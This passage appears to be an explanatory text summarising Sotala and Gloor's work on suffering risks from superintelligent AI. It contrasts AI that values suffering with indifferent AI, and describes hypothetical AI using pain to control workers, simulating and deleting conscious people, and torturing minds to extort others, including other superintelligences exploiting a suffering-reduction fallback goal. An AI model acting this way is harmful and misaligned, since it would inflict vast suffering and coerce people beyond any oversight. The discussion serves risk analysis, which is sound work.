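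The greatest difference may be in how much people would suffer. An AI with a terminal goal of killing humans need not want to hurt them and might prefer quick deaths, but an AI with a reversed version of human values would aim for suffering. Sotala and Gloor are concerned about "suffering risks", in which severe suffering would vastly exceed all the suffering on Earth so far. They cite an estimate that a single star could support 10²⁵ minds. A civilisation or AI could design those minds to produce as much suffering as possible for the energy they used. Many people would consider this worse than extinction, so it could deserve attention even if it were much less likely.

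Indifference could cause enormous suffering too. Sotala and Gloor suggest that an indifferent superintelligence might build workers that feel pain, if pain was an efficient way to control them. It might also run simulations of conscious people to study their psychology and then delete them. Such an AI would stop using these methods if it found more efficient ones, whereas an AI that valued suffering would look for ways to produce more.

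An indifferent AI might even torture minds to extort something from someone who cared about them. This complicates one of the safeguards that Sotala and Gloor discuss, which is to give an AI a simpler fallback goal in case its main goal is faulty. If the fallback goal were to reduce suffering, other superintelligences could create suffering to control the AI.
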